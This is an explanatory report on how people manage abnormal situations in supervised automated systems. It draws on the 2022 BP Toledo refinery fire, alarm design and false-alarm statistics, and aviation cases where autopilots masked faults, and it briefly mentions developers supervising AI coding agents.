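# Managing abnormal situations in human supervision of automated systems

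## What an abnormal situation is and why a person must handle it

In oil refining, chemicals, power generation and similar industries, an abnormal situation is a disturbance that a plant's automatic controls cannot correct, so a person has to step in. Abnormal situation management is the body of research and guidance on how people do this and how their employers can help them. Pilots face much the same task when an aircraft system fails, and more recently people who supervise AI agents face it too. AI agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

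For example, suppose liquid flows into the top of a drum and leaves through a valve at the bottom. A sensor measures the level, and a controller adjusts the valve to keep the level where the plant's staff want it. If a little more liquid arrives, the valve opens further and the staff don't need to know. If much more arrives, the level may keep rising even with the valve fully open. The controller can then do nothing more, because it controls only the valve. This happened in a drum at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022, some hours before a fire there killed two employees. According to *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the flow out of the drum stayed at its maximum for over an hour while the level rose.

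The operator, who watches the plant on screens in a control room, must now handle the rising level. The operator can do things the controller can't, such as cut the feed further upstream, send the liquid somewhere else, or radio a colleague outside to go and look at the drum. Many plants also have a separate emergency shutdown system, which stops a unit when a measurement passes a fixed limit. A shutdown protects people and equipment but interrupts production. The aim of abnormal situation management, according to *Abnormal-Situation Management in Offshore Operations* in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, is to bring the process back to normal before the shutdown system has to act.

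### Supervisory control

For most of a shift the operator oversees a computer that moves the valves. Engineers call this work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it strictly as work in which people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer itself "closes a control loop". This means the computer measures, acts and measures again without asking anyone. The drum controller meets this strict definition. In a looser sense, the term also covers computers that only condense data for display, or that turn a person's command into detailed actions without checking the result.

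Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it and making small adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning from the outcome. The supervisor makes adjustments at very short intervals while monitoring, but lessons feed back into planning only after a long delay. Their simplest example of intervention is a lift operator who sees a late passenger and presses the "door open" button. An abnormal situation also forces the supervisor to move from monitoring to intervening, but it is harder to handle because the supervisor often does not yet know what has gone wrong.

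Automation can respond to extreme events as well as do routine work. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that in a nuclear power plant, extreme abnormalities trigger the emergency safeguards electronically and the operator takes follow-up actions, while less threatening failures are left entirely to the operator. The operator must therefore handle failures that routine control can't correct but that are not yet severe enough to trigger an automatic trip.

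Sheridan and Hennessy reported a common belief that human supervisors far surpass computers in nonroutine circumstances, partly because engineers could not write down the equations of a system, or the criteria for a good outcome, once the system had left its routine. Two decades later, in *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis*, Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and colleagues gave a related reason: a plant usually has enough data to model its normal behaviour but only a few patterns from its abnormal states. Both reasons describe what engineers could model at the time, and what counts as abnormal changes as they automate more. After the Toledo fire, the refinery's new owner fitted an automatic drain to a drum that outside operators used to empty by hand. An ordinary high level in that drum no longer needs a person, so it has largely stopped being an abnormal situation.

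Researchers have begun to apply Sheridan's cycle to AI agents. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use AI coding agents on their own projects and asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervised the work. The resulting cycle has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (the reusable instructions that developers keep for their agents). Unlike Sheridan's cycle, it has separate stages for waiting for the agent's work and reviewing it. The researchers showed participants Sheridan's cycle before they drew their own, which weakens the resemblance as evidence that the older cycle applies to AI agents.

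### Detection, diagnosis and correction

In a later summary of the supervisor's functions, Sheridan's *Automation* lists diagnosing problems as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. In process engineering, Andow's *Alarm Performance Improvement During Abnormal Situations* similarly divides the response to an abnormal situation into detection, diagnosis and correction.

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, such as the drum's level leaving its usual band. When a fault is detected early, the consequences are often milder and operators have more time to act. Diagnosis means finding the cause. The level on the screen might be rising because too much liquid is arriving, because the outlet is blocked, or because the sensor is faulty and the actual level is not rising at all. Each cause needs a different remedy. Andow considers diagnosis usually the hardest stage. Operators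 recognise a fault by its pattern of symptoms, so they can fail to diagnose even a simple fault if they have never seen it before, and they can easily confuse two faults with similar symptoms. Correction is often fairly straightforward once the diagnosis is right, but after severe damage or a large toxic release, operators may only be able to limit the harm.

The size of a plant adds to the difficulty. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues cite a 1984 figure of as many as 1,500 measurements every few seconds in a large plant, and some of these may come from failed sensors.

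People do not always take the stages in order. One outside operator at Toledo told investigators about draining a full vessel by holding a valve open, then seeing it refill as soon as the valve closed. The operator had corrected the level briefly without diagnosing the source of the liquid, which was still flowing in.

### Drawing the line around "abnormal"

The Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, a group of companies and universities, defines an abnormal situation as an undesired disturbance or incident in a plant "with which the control system is not able to cope", so that a human must intervene to supplement the controls. The CSB and others quote this definition. Together, its two conditions distinguish an abnormal situation from several things that people often confuse with it.

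A disturbance is a change that pushes the process away from its intended state, such as a feed that arrives more concentrated than usual. Most disturbances never become abnormal situations. According to CEP Magazine's *Spotlight on Safety* (2018), an automated system usually corrects the deviation, and the operations team takes over only if the system cannot.

The word "fault" has two meanings in this literature. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues use it for the visible departure from normal, such as a high temperature in a reactor, and call the failed coolant pump behind it the root cause. Andow uses "fault" for what lies behind the symptoms. This sense is more practical for an operator because it separates the problem to be found from its symptoms. Such a fault can exist for a long time without causing an abnormal situation, as when a heat exchanger slowly clogs and the controller compensates.

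An alarm is a signal meant to alert the operator to an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Andow notes that measurement noise can set alarms off and that many alarms lead to no action, so an alarm does not always mean that something is wrong. A plant can also get into trouble without an alarm sounding.

An abnormal situation differs from an emergency in what the operator is trying to achieve. A chart in *ASM and the Human Side of Safety* (Bullemer, 2010) lists normal, abnormal and emergency modes of operation alongside a series of goals, which are to keep the plant normal, return it to normal, bring it to a safe state and minimise the impact. In an abnormal situation the operator is still trying to restore normal operation, whereas in an emergency safety has replaced that aim. One event can pass through both, and JPT describes abnormal situations ranging from a simple upset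 that is quickly corrected to an incident that ends in shutdown and evacuation.

Aviation has no such settled line between abnormal situations and emergencies. In *The Emergency and Abnormal Situations Project*, NASA researchers Burian, Dismukes and Barshi (2003) asked how the two differ and whether the distinction matters. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) describes two contrasting flights. In one, a warning light reports a failure in the system that takes air from the engines, the first officer runs a checklist and the flight continues. In the other, a galley fire fills the cockpit with smoke and the displays go black. The paper compares such events by their risk, time pressure, complexity, workload and novelty, which is more informative than choosing between two labels. This approach also allows for the fact that a crew may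 not know at first which kind of event it faces, since an odd smell can come from a fire or from the air conditioning.

### Too narrow and too wide

BP's Toledo refinery had its own abnormal situation management policy, written in 2015, and the policy shows what happens when the line is in the wrong place. It covered seven situations:

- losing instruments that affect a safety system
- losing valves or other actuators that affect a safety system
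- unusual pipe routings in the tank area that no procedure covers
- bypassing equipment without a procedure
- changing the normal operation of refinery-wide systems
- running on with a leaking valve that belongs to a safety system
- bypassing an independent protection layer, meaning one of the separate safeguards against an accident

Staff could continue once they had filled in a form, ranked the risk and obtained signatures. The CSB judged this closer to an emergency form of management of change, the review a plant carries out before altering equipment or practice.

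The list did not include the overfilling drum or the high pressure in a distillation tower, which forced open the tower's relief valves at least 11 times that day and stayed above the alarm point for roughly eight hours. Staff had also bypassed a whole processing unit, which the policy did not cover because the refinery had a procedure for doing so. All three meet the consortium's definition. The CSB identified eleven abnormal situations in the 24 hours before the fire and found that refinery personnel had not recognised them as such.

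Investigators therefore recommended a broader definition, "such as that defined by the CCPS", the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which is part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). AIChE's glossary entry *Abnormal Situation* describes a disturbance with which "the basic process control system of the process cannot cope". This is much broader than the refinery's list but barely broader than the consortium's definition. It doesn't require a human to intervene, so, read strictly, it includes a disturbance that the shutdown system handles without human help, which the consortium's definition arguably excludes. The two definitions are similar because the consortium contributed to the CCPS book on the subject, as AIChE's *Guidelines for Managing Abnormal Situation* (2023) records.

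The broader wording is useful in practice because a list of equipment conditions can include only what its writers foresaw. An upset that nobody recognises as abnormal does not trigger any special guidance. According to the CSB, staff at Toledo had to improvise.

A definition can also be too wide. EEMUA's *Abnormal Situation*, a glossary entry from a British engineering users' association, counts any disturbance that moves a plant from its normal operating state. ASM Consortium's *Abnormal Situation Management*, a presentation, uses this wording in its notes but the narrower one on the slide above them. The wide definition may be useful for calculating lost production, but it includes every small disturbance that a controller corrects, so it does not help an operator decide when to act.

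The consortium's narrower definition also has a weakness, because no instrument shows that the controls cannot cope and someone has to judge it. Managers and engineers at Toledo met on the afternoon of the fire and decided that shutting the unit down was unnecessary. Besides a new definition, the CSB therefore wanted the policy to name predictable cases, such as the opening of an emergency relief valve. It also advised companies to set operating limits beyond which the special procedures apply, since it is much easier to see on a gauge that a limit has been passed than to judge whether the controls can cope.

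### Where the guidance came from

The consortium grew out of a complaint about alarms. Digital control systems had made alarms easy to add, and operators were becoming overwhelmed by the number of them. In 1990 Honeywell, which makes such systems, formed a task force of 25 customer representatives to work on the problem. An explosion at a Phillips petrochemical plant in October 1989 had added urgency, according to a later ASM Consortium presentation. By 1992 the task force had concluded that alarms were only part of a larger problem. Honeywell studied this larger problem in 1993 with Amoco, Chevron, Exxon and Shell, and in 1994 these companies founded the consortium with BP, Mobil, Texaco and others. The first research programme cost about $16.6 million, and Process Engineering's *Extension for abnormality research* (2000) puts the US government's share at 49%. Although BP was a founding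 member, the CSB found no evidence that its Toledo refinery had used the consortium's guidance.

NASA's Emergency and Abnormal Situations project began separately, at the Ames Research Center in California, to improve checklists, training and crew coordination for airline emergencies. The NASA team addressed the consortium's quarterly meeting in October 2003. *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2003), the slides from that talk, describes events that are urgent and ambiguous, and procedures that crews practise twice a year or less and that deal with single aircraft systems instead of the whole situation. Refinery staff would have recognised this problem. The cases all come from aviation, so the meeting is evidence of a shared concern but not of joint research.

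The consortium also produced the figures that writers on the subject most often repeat. From incident reports at several sites, it attributed an average of 42% of incidents to people and their work context, 36% to equipment and 22% to the process itself. Across the sites, the share for people ranged from 35% to 58%, and the share for the process from 3% to 35%. The "people" category includes training, procedures and organisation as well as operators' mistakes. The categories also overlap, since another ASM Consortium presentation attributes 76% of equipment failures to running equipment outside its proper range. Moving all of those failures into the "people" category would raise its share to about 69%. That would overstate the share, because a process upset can push equipment out of range without anyone's error, but it shows how much the split depends on how far back the analyst traces the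 causes. JPT reports that when the consortium later examined 32 major incident reports, the three most common types of failure were in hazard analysis and communication, first-line leadership, and systems for continuous improvement, none of which is an operator's slip at the console.

The consortium estimated from production records that unexpected events take 3–8% of a plant's capacity, which costs the US petrochemical industry at least $10 billion a year. Cochran, Miller and Bullemer, in *Abnormal Situation Management*, give at least $20 billion for the US economy. The consortium also estimated that accidents, spread over the years, cost about as much as everyday shortfalls. If the larger figure includes accidents, that would explain why it is double. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues also give $20 billion, but they cite a 1995 article that the consortium lists among its overview references,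 so theirs is hardly a separate estimate.

Honeywell led the consortium, owned the trademark on "Abnormal Situation Management" and stood to sell the remedies, so it had a reason to find the problem large. But the production data came from studies at working plants, and the member companies paid dues and would be buying the remedies. The 3–8% is best read as a rough measure of the production some plants lost in the 1990s. It relies on a wide definition of "abnormal" that counts a day of low output whether or not an operator had to step in.

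## Detecting a rare fault: thresholds, false alarms and hidden faults

A person can diagnose and correct a fault only after someone or an instrument has detected it. Faults are hard to detect because measurements vary even when nothing is wrong. A high reading from a liquid-level sensor may come from a real fault or from sloshing, and an alarm system has to classify it as one or the other.

Signal detection theory, which began in radar research and later spread to psychology, sorts a detector's results into four types. When a fault is present, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When there is no fault, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The theory also separates a detector's sensitivity, which is how well it distinguishes a faulty plant from a healthy one, from its threshold, which is how much evidence it needs before it sounds an alarm.

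### Thresholds and sensitivity

Tightening an alarm limit causes more false alarms, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a sensor reads the level in a healthy drum once a minute, and the readings follow a bell curve with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 2 points. If the limit is 56%, three standard deviations above the average, 0.13% of readings will exceed it by chance, which is about two false alarms a day. If the limit is 54%, two standard deviations above the average, 2.3% of readings will exceed it, or about 33 a day.

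Suppose a fault makes the level climb by half a point a minute. The average passes 54% after eight minutes and 56% after twelve, so the tighter limit gives four minutes' more warning but adds about 31 false alarms a day. Successive readings in a real plant are less independent than these, which would change the counts, but the tighter limit would still give earlier warning and more false alarms. Andow calls tighter limits the most obvious way to detect faults sooner, and reports that many companies tried them and got many spurious alarms.

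The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the healthy and faulty averages in standard deviations. If a fault holds the drum's average at 56%, d′ is (56 − 50) / 2 = 3. A limit of 54% then catches 84% of the faulty readings, and a limit of 56% catches 50% with far fewer false alarms. Moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and d′ stays at 3. Better evidence reduces both kinds. With a sensor that scatters half as much, d′ is 6, and a limit of 53% catches 99.9% of faulty readings with false alarms on only 0.13% of healthy ones.

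The best threshold depends on the cost of each error and on the base rate, meaning how often the fault occurs among all the occasions on which it could. If p is the base rate and correct outcomes cost nothing, the alarm should sound when the reading is more probable under a fault than under normal conditions by a factor of at least:

(1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose a fault is present in 1 of 10,000 checks, and missing it does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. The alarm should then sound only when the evidence is at least about 10 times as likely with the fault as without it. Designers who treat false alarms as harmless will set this threshold too low.

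### Why most alarms for a rare fault are false

Consider a detector that catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks. It sounds excellent. But if the fault is present in only 1 of 10,000 checks, a million checks will include 100 faults and 999,900 healthy cases. The detector catches 99 of the faults and gives 9,999 false alarms, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, where h is the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate:

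probability of a fault, given an alarm = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

At one check a minute, this detector would give about 14 false alarms a day and one true alarm about once a week. The table shows how the share of alarms that are correct changes with the other two numbers when the hit rate stays at 99%.

| Fault present in | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.1% | False-alarm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
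| 1 of 10,000 checks | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 of 1,000 checks | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 of 100 checks | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Making the fault ten times as common has almost exactly the same effect on the share of alarms that are correct as cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth. The hit rate matters much less. Raising it from 99% to 100% barely changes that share, and even if a detector missed half the faults, 0.5% of its alarms would still be correct. Designers want faults to stay rare, so they have to work on the false-alarm rate. One way is to follow each alarm with a second check that uses different evidence. If the second check is as good as the first and its errors are independent, about half of the alarms that pass both are correct, while the share of faults caught falls only from 99% to 98%.

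Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The detector in the example is right in 99% of its checks, but one that never sounded an alarm would be right in 99.99%.

### What false alarms and misses do to operators

An operator familiar with this detector would have good reason to doubt its alarms and to trust its silence, which is wrong only about once in a million times. Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting as if there is a fault when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is acting as if there is none when the alarm is silent. His account suggests that false alarms should mainly weaken compliance and misses should mainly weaken reliance.

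Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. The gauge failed on half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no help and a second had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 60% of trials. One of these alarms caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

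False alarms slowed students' responses to true alarms. Those whose alarm often sounded falsely took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alarm and 0.91 seconds on comparable trials with no alarm. They were also worse than the unaided group at telling failures from normal readings, with a d′ of 2.04 against 3.03. Students whose alarm often missed failures responded in 0.37 seconds when it did sound, so the misses had not made them doubt it.

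The researchers measured reliance by joystick error in the seconds before any failure or alarm, when a student who trusted the silent alarm could ignore the gauge. Misses made tracking worse, as Meyer's account predicts, but so did false alarms. The average error was 243 in the false-alarm group and 182 in the miss group, a difference that could be due to chance. Together, the two groups did worse than the unaided students. The false-alarm group had no reason to watch the gauge while the alarm was silent, because its alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable.

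An earlier simulation of drone flights by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had suggested the same. In the eye-tracking data, frequent false alerts drew pilots' gaze to the system gauges and away from their other tasks, but the experiment had too little statistical power to be conclusive.

The student experiment is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size in a control room. Each group had only seven or eight people, and the researchers told them in advance which kind of alarm error to expect. Some of the slowness was also sensible, since only 40 of the false-alarm group's 72 alarms were real, so a quick look at the gauge was worthwhile. The biggest difference from a plant is how often failures occurred. One came about every minute, and when the alarm missed one, students in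 the miss group accepted its silence only 5% of the time. An operator waiting for a fault that occurs once a year is unlikely to check as consistently.

### Faults that automation hides

In the experiment, every failure showed on the gauge. A fault may not show there if a controller is correcting its effects, as the drum's controller does when extra liquid arrives. While the level stays at 50%, its reading has a d′ of zero for this fault, so no alarm limit on the level will detect it. The fault shows instead in the valve's position. By the time the level starts to rise, the fault has already been growing, and the operator has lost that time to respond.

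This happened to China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985. The outer right engine lost power at 41,000 feet, which tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. The autopilot countered by turning the control wheel to the left. It could not use the rudder, which is the proper remedy, and could turn the wheel only about 23°. Flight recorder data in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show how the fault stayed hidden and then emerged.

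| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | at the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, autopilot switched off | 64° right |

For about the first minute, the control wheel turned a long way while the aircraft hardly rolled. The crew knew that the engine had failed, and the captain was watching the falling airspeed. By the time he switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster, the aircraft was already far over on its side. It then rolled onto its back and fell more than 30,000 feet before the captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people aboard were seriously injured. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".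 It named the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

### Norman's argument about feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argued instead that the trouble was poor feedback, not too much automation. If the captain had handed control to the first officer rather than the autopilot, Norman reasoned, the first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have looked for the reason. The autopilot made the same corrections silently. Norman suggested that designers leave out such feedback because the automation works perfectly well without it.

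Two other cases support the argument. In one, an autopilot was compensating, without alerting the crew, for a fuel leak that had left the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The crew discovered this only after the flight engineer remarked on an odd fuel reading, which led the captain to notice that the control wheel was turned to one side. The other case involved no automation, and suggests that an unresponsive person can hide a problem as well as a machine can. In 1979 the captain of a commuter aircraft became incapacitated during an approach. The first officer did not realise it, because this captain hardly ever answered callouts anyway, and the aircraft crashed.

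Norman is too kind to the crew of Flight 006. He describes them as unaware of the developing problem and short of time, but the NTSB found that they knew about the engine and had more than three minutes. An obvious objection to the whole argument is that the crew already had feedback. The wheel turned in front of the pilots, and for most of the last minute the captain's main attitude instrument showed the growing bank. On this view, the crew stopped looking because they trusted the automation, and they would not have read additional feedback either.

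Norman accepted that the information had been available but thought the wheel was a poor signal. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the flight engineer missed the turned wheel despite having read the report of the original incident. This is some evidence for Norman's view, because an engineer who had been forewarned is less likely to have forgotten about the wheel, but it comes from one crew on one occasion.

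A later accident also supports the objection. On 9 January 2021 a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 crashed after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 62 people aboard. According to FlightGlobal, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, called for less thrust, but friction held the right-hand lever in place. The left-hand lever moved further back to compensate, and the growing imbalance rolled the aircraft to the left. AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* quotes the investigators' finding that the control wheel was turned to the right throughout this roll, much the same clue as in 1985. The levers had also moved visibly apart. According to Aviacionline's *Pilot error the main cause of the Sriwijaya Air crash*, investigators concluded that the pilots had enough time to monitor the levers, and suggested that complacency and confirmation bias had led them to monitor less.

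This aircraft had an automatic monitor for uneven thrust, but a wrong signal from the wing's spoilers kept it from acting in time. A warning sounded when the bank reached 37°, but the pilots then steered further left, which made the roll worse. On a flight ten months earlier, a crew under the same captain had noticed a similar imbalance and matched the thrust levers again, but only after the aircraft had banked 41°.

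The cases support a narrower claim than Norman's. Crews repeatedly overlook a slowly moving control, so its position is not enough feedback by itself. But better feedback does not guarantee a recovery, because a clear warning can come too late or the crew can misread it. Accidents also cannot show how much of the failure came from a weak signal and how much from complacency. Separating the two would take the experiment Norman proposed, comparing a silent autopilot with one that comments on its corrections. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman put more weight on complacency and recalled the original article as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it does nearly everything.

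Reducing automation can also provide feedback. The NTSB thought a captain flying by hand would probably have been more alert to the growing imbalance, because holding the aircraft level would have required more and more correction.

### Earlier detection without more false alarms

An autopilot that reports when it is correcting "more than usual" needs a threshold, and turbulence will sometimes push its corrections past it. Norman conceded that existing attempts at such feedback irritated people as much as they informed them. A useful remedy therefore has to improve the evidence of a fault or make better use of it, not just add another alarm.

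A simple improvement is to sound the alarm only after two high readings in a row. In the drum example, this cuts false alarms at the 54% limit from about 33 a day to fewer than one and delays the alarm by roughly one minute. It still gives an earlier warning than the looser 56% limit, with fewer false alarms. The gain is smaller in practice because real noise often lasts longer than one reading.

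Graded alarms show how probable a fault is instead of only whether a measurement has crossed a threshold. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed them in 1988 as "likelihood alarm displays". Suppose the drum's display is amber between 54% and 58% and red above 58%, and a fault that holds the average at 56% is present in 1 of 10,000 readings. About 1 in 330 amber readings and about 1 in 3 red readings would then come from a fault. Operators can reasonably finish what they are doing before they look into an amber reading. But 68% of the faulty readings are amber and only 16% are red, so operators who learn to ignore amber will miss most of the early evidence.

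To reveal a fault that a controller is hiding, the display should show what the controller is doing. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) lists trend systems, which plot measurements over time, among the sources of information that operators need besides alarms. A trend of the drum's level would be flat, but a trend of the valve position, with the fully open position marked, would show how much further the controller could open the valve. On Flight 006, an alert set at 20° of wheel would have come about half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain switched the autopilot off, though he might not have acted on it. The Norwegian guidance also describes alarms based on a mathematical model that runs alongside the process. Such an alarm can go off when the valve is open further than the known inflow explains,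 even if the level is normal.

Statistical software applies the same idea to many measurements at once. It learns how flows, temperatures and valve positions usually move together, and flags combinations that don't fit, even when each measurement is within its own limits. Around 2000 the ASM Consortium was testing such software at three members' sites, using four techniques: multivariate statistics, analysis of trend shapes, neural networks that group similar states, and checks on the sensors. Andow reported an accuracy of 70–80% and called it encouraging, though too low for widespread use.

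It is unclear what that percentage meant, and the meaning matters. If 80% of the software's alarms were right, it would have been far better than most detectors of rare faults. If it caught 80% of faults and gave a false alarm on 20% of healthy checks, then for a fault present in 1 of 10,000 checks, only about 1 alarm in 2,500 would be real. The same ambiguity affects any accuracy figure for newer anomaly-detection software. A plant considering such software needs to know how many false alarms each operator will get in a day, how much earlier the software detects real faults than the existing alarms do, and whether the test included faults that the developers had not prepared for. The consortium's prototype, AEGIS, handled every fault in its simulated refinery unit, but its developers had modelled those faults beforehand. Andow also warned that advanced software would bring little benefit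 until a plant had repaired its ordinary alarm system.

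## Alarm floods and how alarms are managed

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than one operator can respond to them. An operator who can deal with any single alarm may still fail when dozens arrive together. Companies commonly count more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as a flood, although the number an operator can handle depends on the plant, the operator and the response the alarms require.

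"Flood" describes a period of time, while "nuisance" and "standing" describe individual alarms. A nuisance alarm is false, needs no action or repeats what the operator already knows. Many nuisance alarms occur because a measurement hovers around its limit and keeps crossing it. On the evening of the Toledo fire, one alarm sounded 22 times in a minute, according to the CSB.

A standing alarm stays on for a long time. The alarm on Toledo's crude oil tower correctly indicated high pressure, but it was on for most of that day, so it could not alert operators each time the pressure rose further and forced open the relief valves.

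Nuisance alarms also do harm when there is no flood. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites Sorkin's 1989 suggestion that people regularly disable warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and process plants. However, removing nuisance alarms would not eliminate floods, because a flood can consist entirely of true alarms.

### Why one fault sets off many alarms

Pipes connect the parts of a plant, so a fault in one part disturbs the others. If a pump stops, the flow downstream falls, the vessel the pump was emptying fills up, the vessel it was filling runs low, and anything the liquid was cooling gets hotter. Each of these changes can set off an alarm.

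Engineers often increase the number of alarms by giving one measurement two limits, or one vessel two sensors. One Toledo drum had a high-level alarm at 68% and a "high-high" alarm at 70%. The level rose so fast that evening that both sounded in the same minute. Shutting down a unit causes another burst of alarms, because its low-flow and low-pressure alarms sound even though everyone expects low flow and pressure.

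Digital control systems made this worse by making alarms much easier to add. On an older control panel, each alarm needed its own wiring and its own lit window, and wall space was limited, so engineers had to choose which alarms to include. In a digital system the measurement is already in the computer, and adding an alarm means typing in a limit. Andow, writing around 2000, reported that typical systems had grown in 20 years from a few hundred alarms to many hundreds or thousands. Plants often added alarms and rarely deleted them. Some averaged more than one alarm a minute even in normal operation, and accident reports commonly described bursts such as 40 alarms in the first minute.

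Another reason to add alarms is that a team reviewing a plant's hazards can count an alarm, together with the operator's response to it, as a safeguard. Toledo's reviewers did this for high liquid level in the drum that later overflowed. Each such alarm may be reasonable by itself, but the same operator has to respond to all of them, possibly within the same few minutes.

### The Toledo refinery fire

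The fire on 20 September 2022 followed about 24 hours of linked upsets. They began in a drum where water separated from naphtha, a light and very flammable liquid that the refinery distilled from crude oil in a tower. At about 7:10 p.m. on 19 September, an operator partly closed the drum's water valve to send more water to another unit, and the water level in the drum rose. The refinery had replaced the water-level sensor that summer, but nobody had told the operators that water would now spill into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 69% instead of 100%.

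The water flowed downstream into the gas plant and raised the pressure in the pipes beyond it. A relief valve there opened at about 3:20 a.m. and again after 7 a.m. A second valve then began to open and close so violently that the vibration broke a small drain line off the main pipe. More than 60,000 pounds of naphtha escaped but did not catch fire. Staff shut down the hydrotreater, the unit that processes the naphtha, and bypassed the gas plant. The bypass left a path open from a tower in the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, which feeds the refinery's furnaces and boilers and normally holds only gas.

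The crude tower kept running all day, although its naphtha could now go only to storage. At 4:56 p.m. a night-shift operator began to cut off the light crude oil, about a third of the tower's feed, to make less naphtha. A pump automatically replaced the light crude with heavy crude. The abrupt change upset the tower, which sent a surge of vapour to the naphtha drum, where it condensed.

| Time | Event |
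|---|---|
| 5:39 p.m. | The naphtha drum's high and high-high level alarms sound |
| 5:41 | An operator opens a valve to send naphtha to the bypassed gas plant |
| 5:53 | High-level alarms sound for the gas plant's tower |
| 6:06 | An operator temporarily hides the tower's alarms |
| 6:09 | Naphtha starts to overflow from the tower into the fuel gas drum |
| 6:10 | The fuel gas drum's high-level alarms sound |
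| 6:15 | The fuel gas drum's high-high alarm sounds |
| 6:16 or 6:17 | An operator radios colleagues outside to check the drum |
| 6:20 | Naphtha reaches a furnace, which gives off black smoke |
| 6:32 | Two workers start draining the drum onto the ground |
| 6:46 | The vapour cloud ignites |
| 7:04 | An operator closes the valve opened at 5:41 |

The operators opened the valve at 5:41 because the naphtha drum was about to overflow into a compressor and shut down another unit. They thought the gas plant could store the liquid. They did not know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the gas plant's tower, which made the tower fill faster.

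Outside, workers opened the fuel gas drum's normal drain lines. Two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, one an operator and the other a trainee, stayed to finish the job. They may have believed, as their colleagues did, that the liquid was a water-based solution. When they opened a valve beside one of the level sensors, the sensor's reading fell to zero, and a control-room operator thought the level was dropping. At about 6:38 they opened a larger valve on the side of the drum. A nearby gas detector had already reached its alarm limit, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room. Both brothers died of their burns.

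The console that covered these units received 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., about one every 12 seconds. On the night shift it received between 24 and 281 in each 10-minute period. The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm was high priority and coloured accordingly, but the operator took six or seven minutes to act on it (the CSB gives both times for the radio call). The console received 55 alarms in that time. One operator remembered "feeling very overwhelmed" as the alarms kept coming.

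The CSB concluded that the alarm flood contributed to the accident, but the delay before the radio call was probably not its worst effect. Naphtha was entering the drum at more than 18,700 barrels a day, and the drain line to the flare system, the only closed route out, could carry about 9,800. The workers could not have kept up even if they had started draining at 6:10. The effective remedy was to close the valve from the control room, which required the operators to work out where the liquid was coming from.

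The most frequent alarm between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m., which sounded 22 times in a minute, pointed to the fault by reporting high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. By then, the alarm flood was a bigger obstacle to diagnosing the fault than to detecting it.

Fewer alarms might not have prevented the overflow. The operators had no procedure for a high level in either drum and no display comparing the flow into the gas plant with the flow out. A similar overflow had happened in 2019, but the company had not effectively told operators about it. One operator described the evening's events to investigators as a "normal upset". This suggests that the operator misjudged the danger as well as being short of time, which is also relevant to when the refinery should have shut the unit down.

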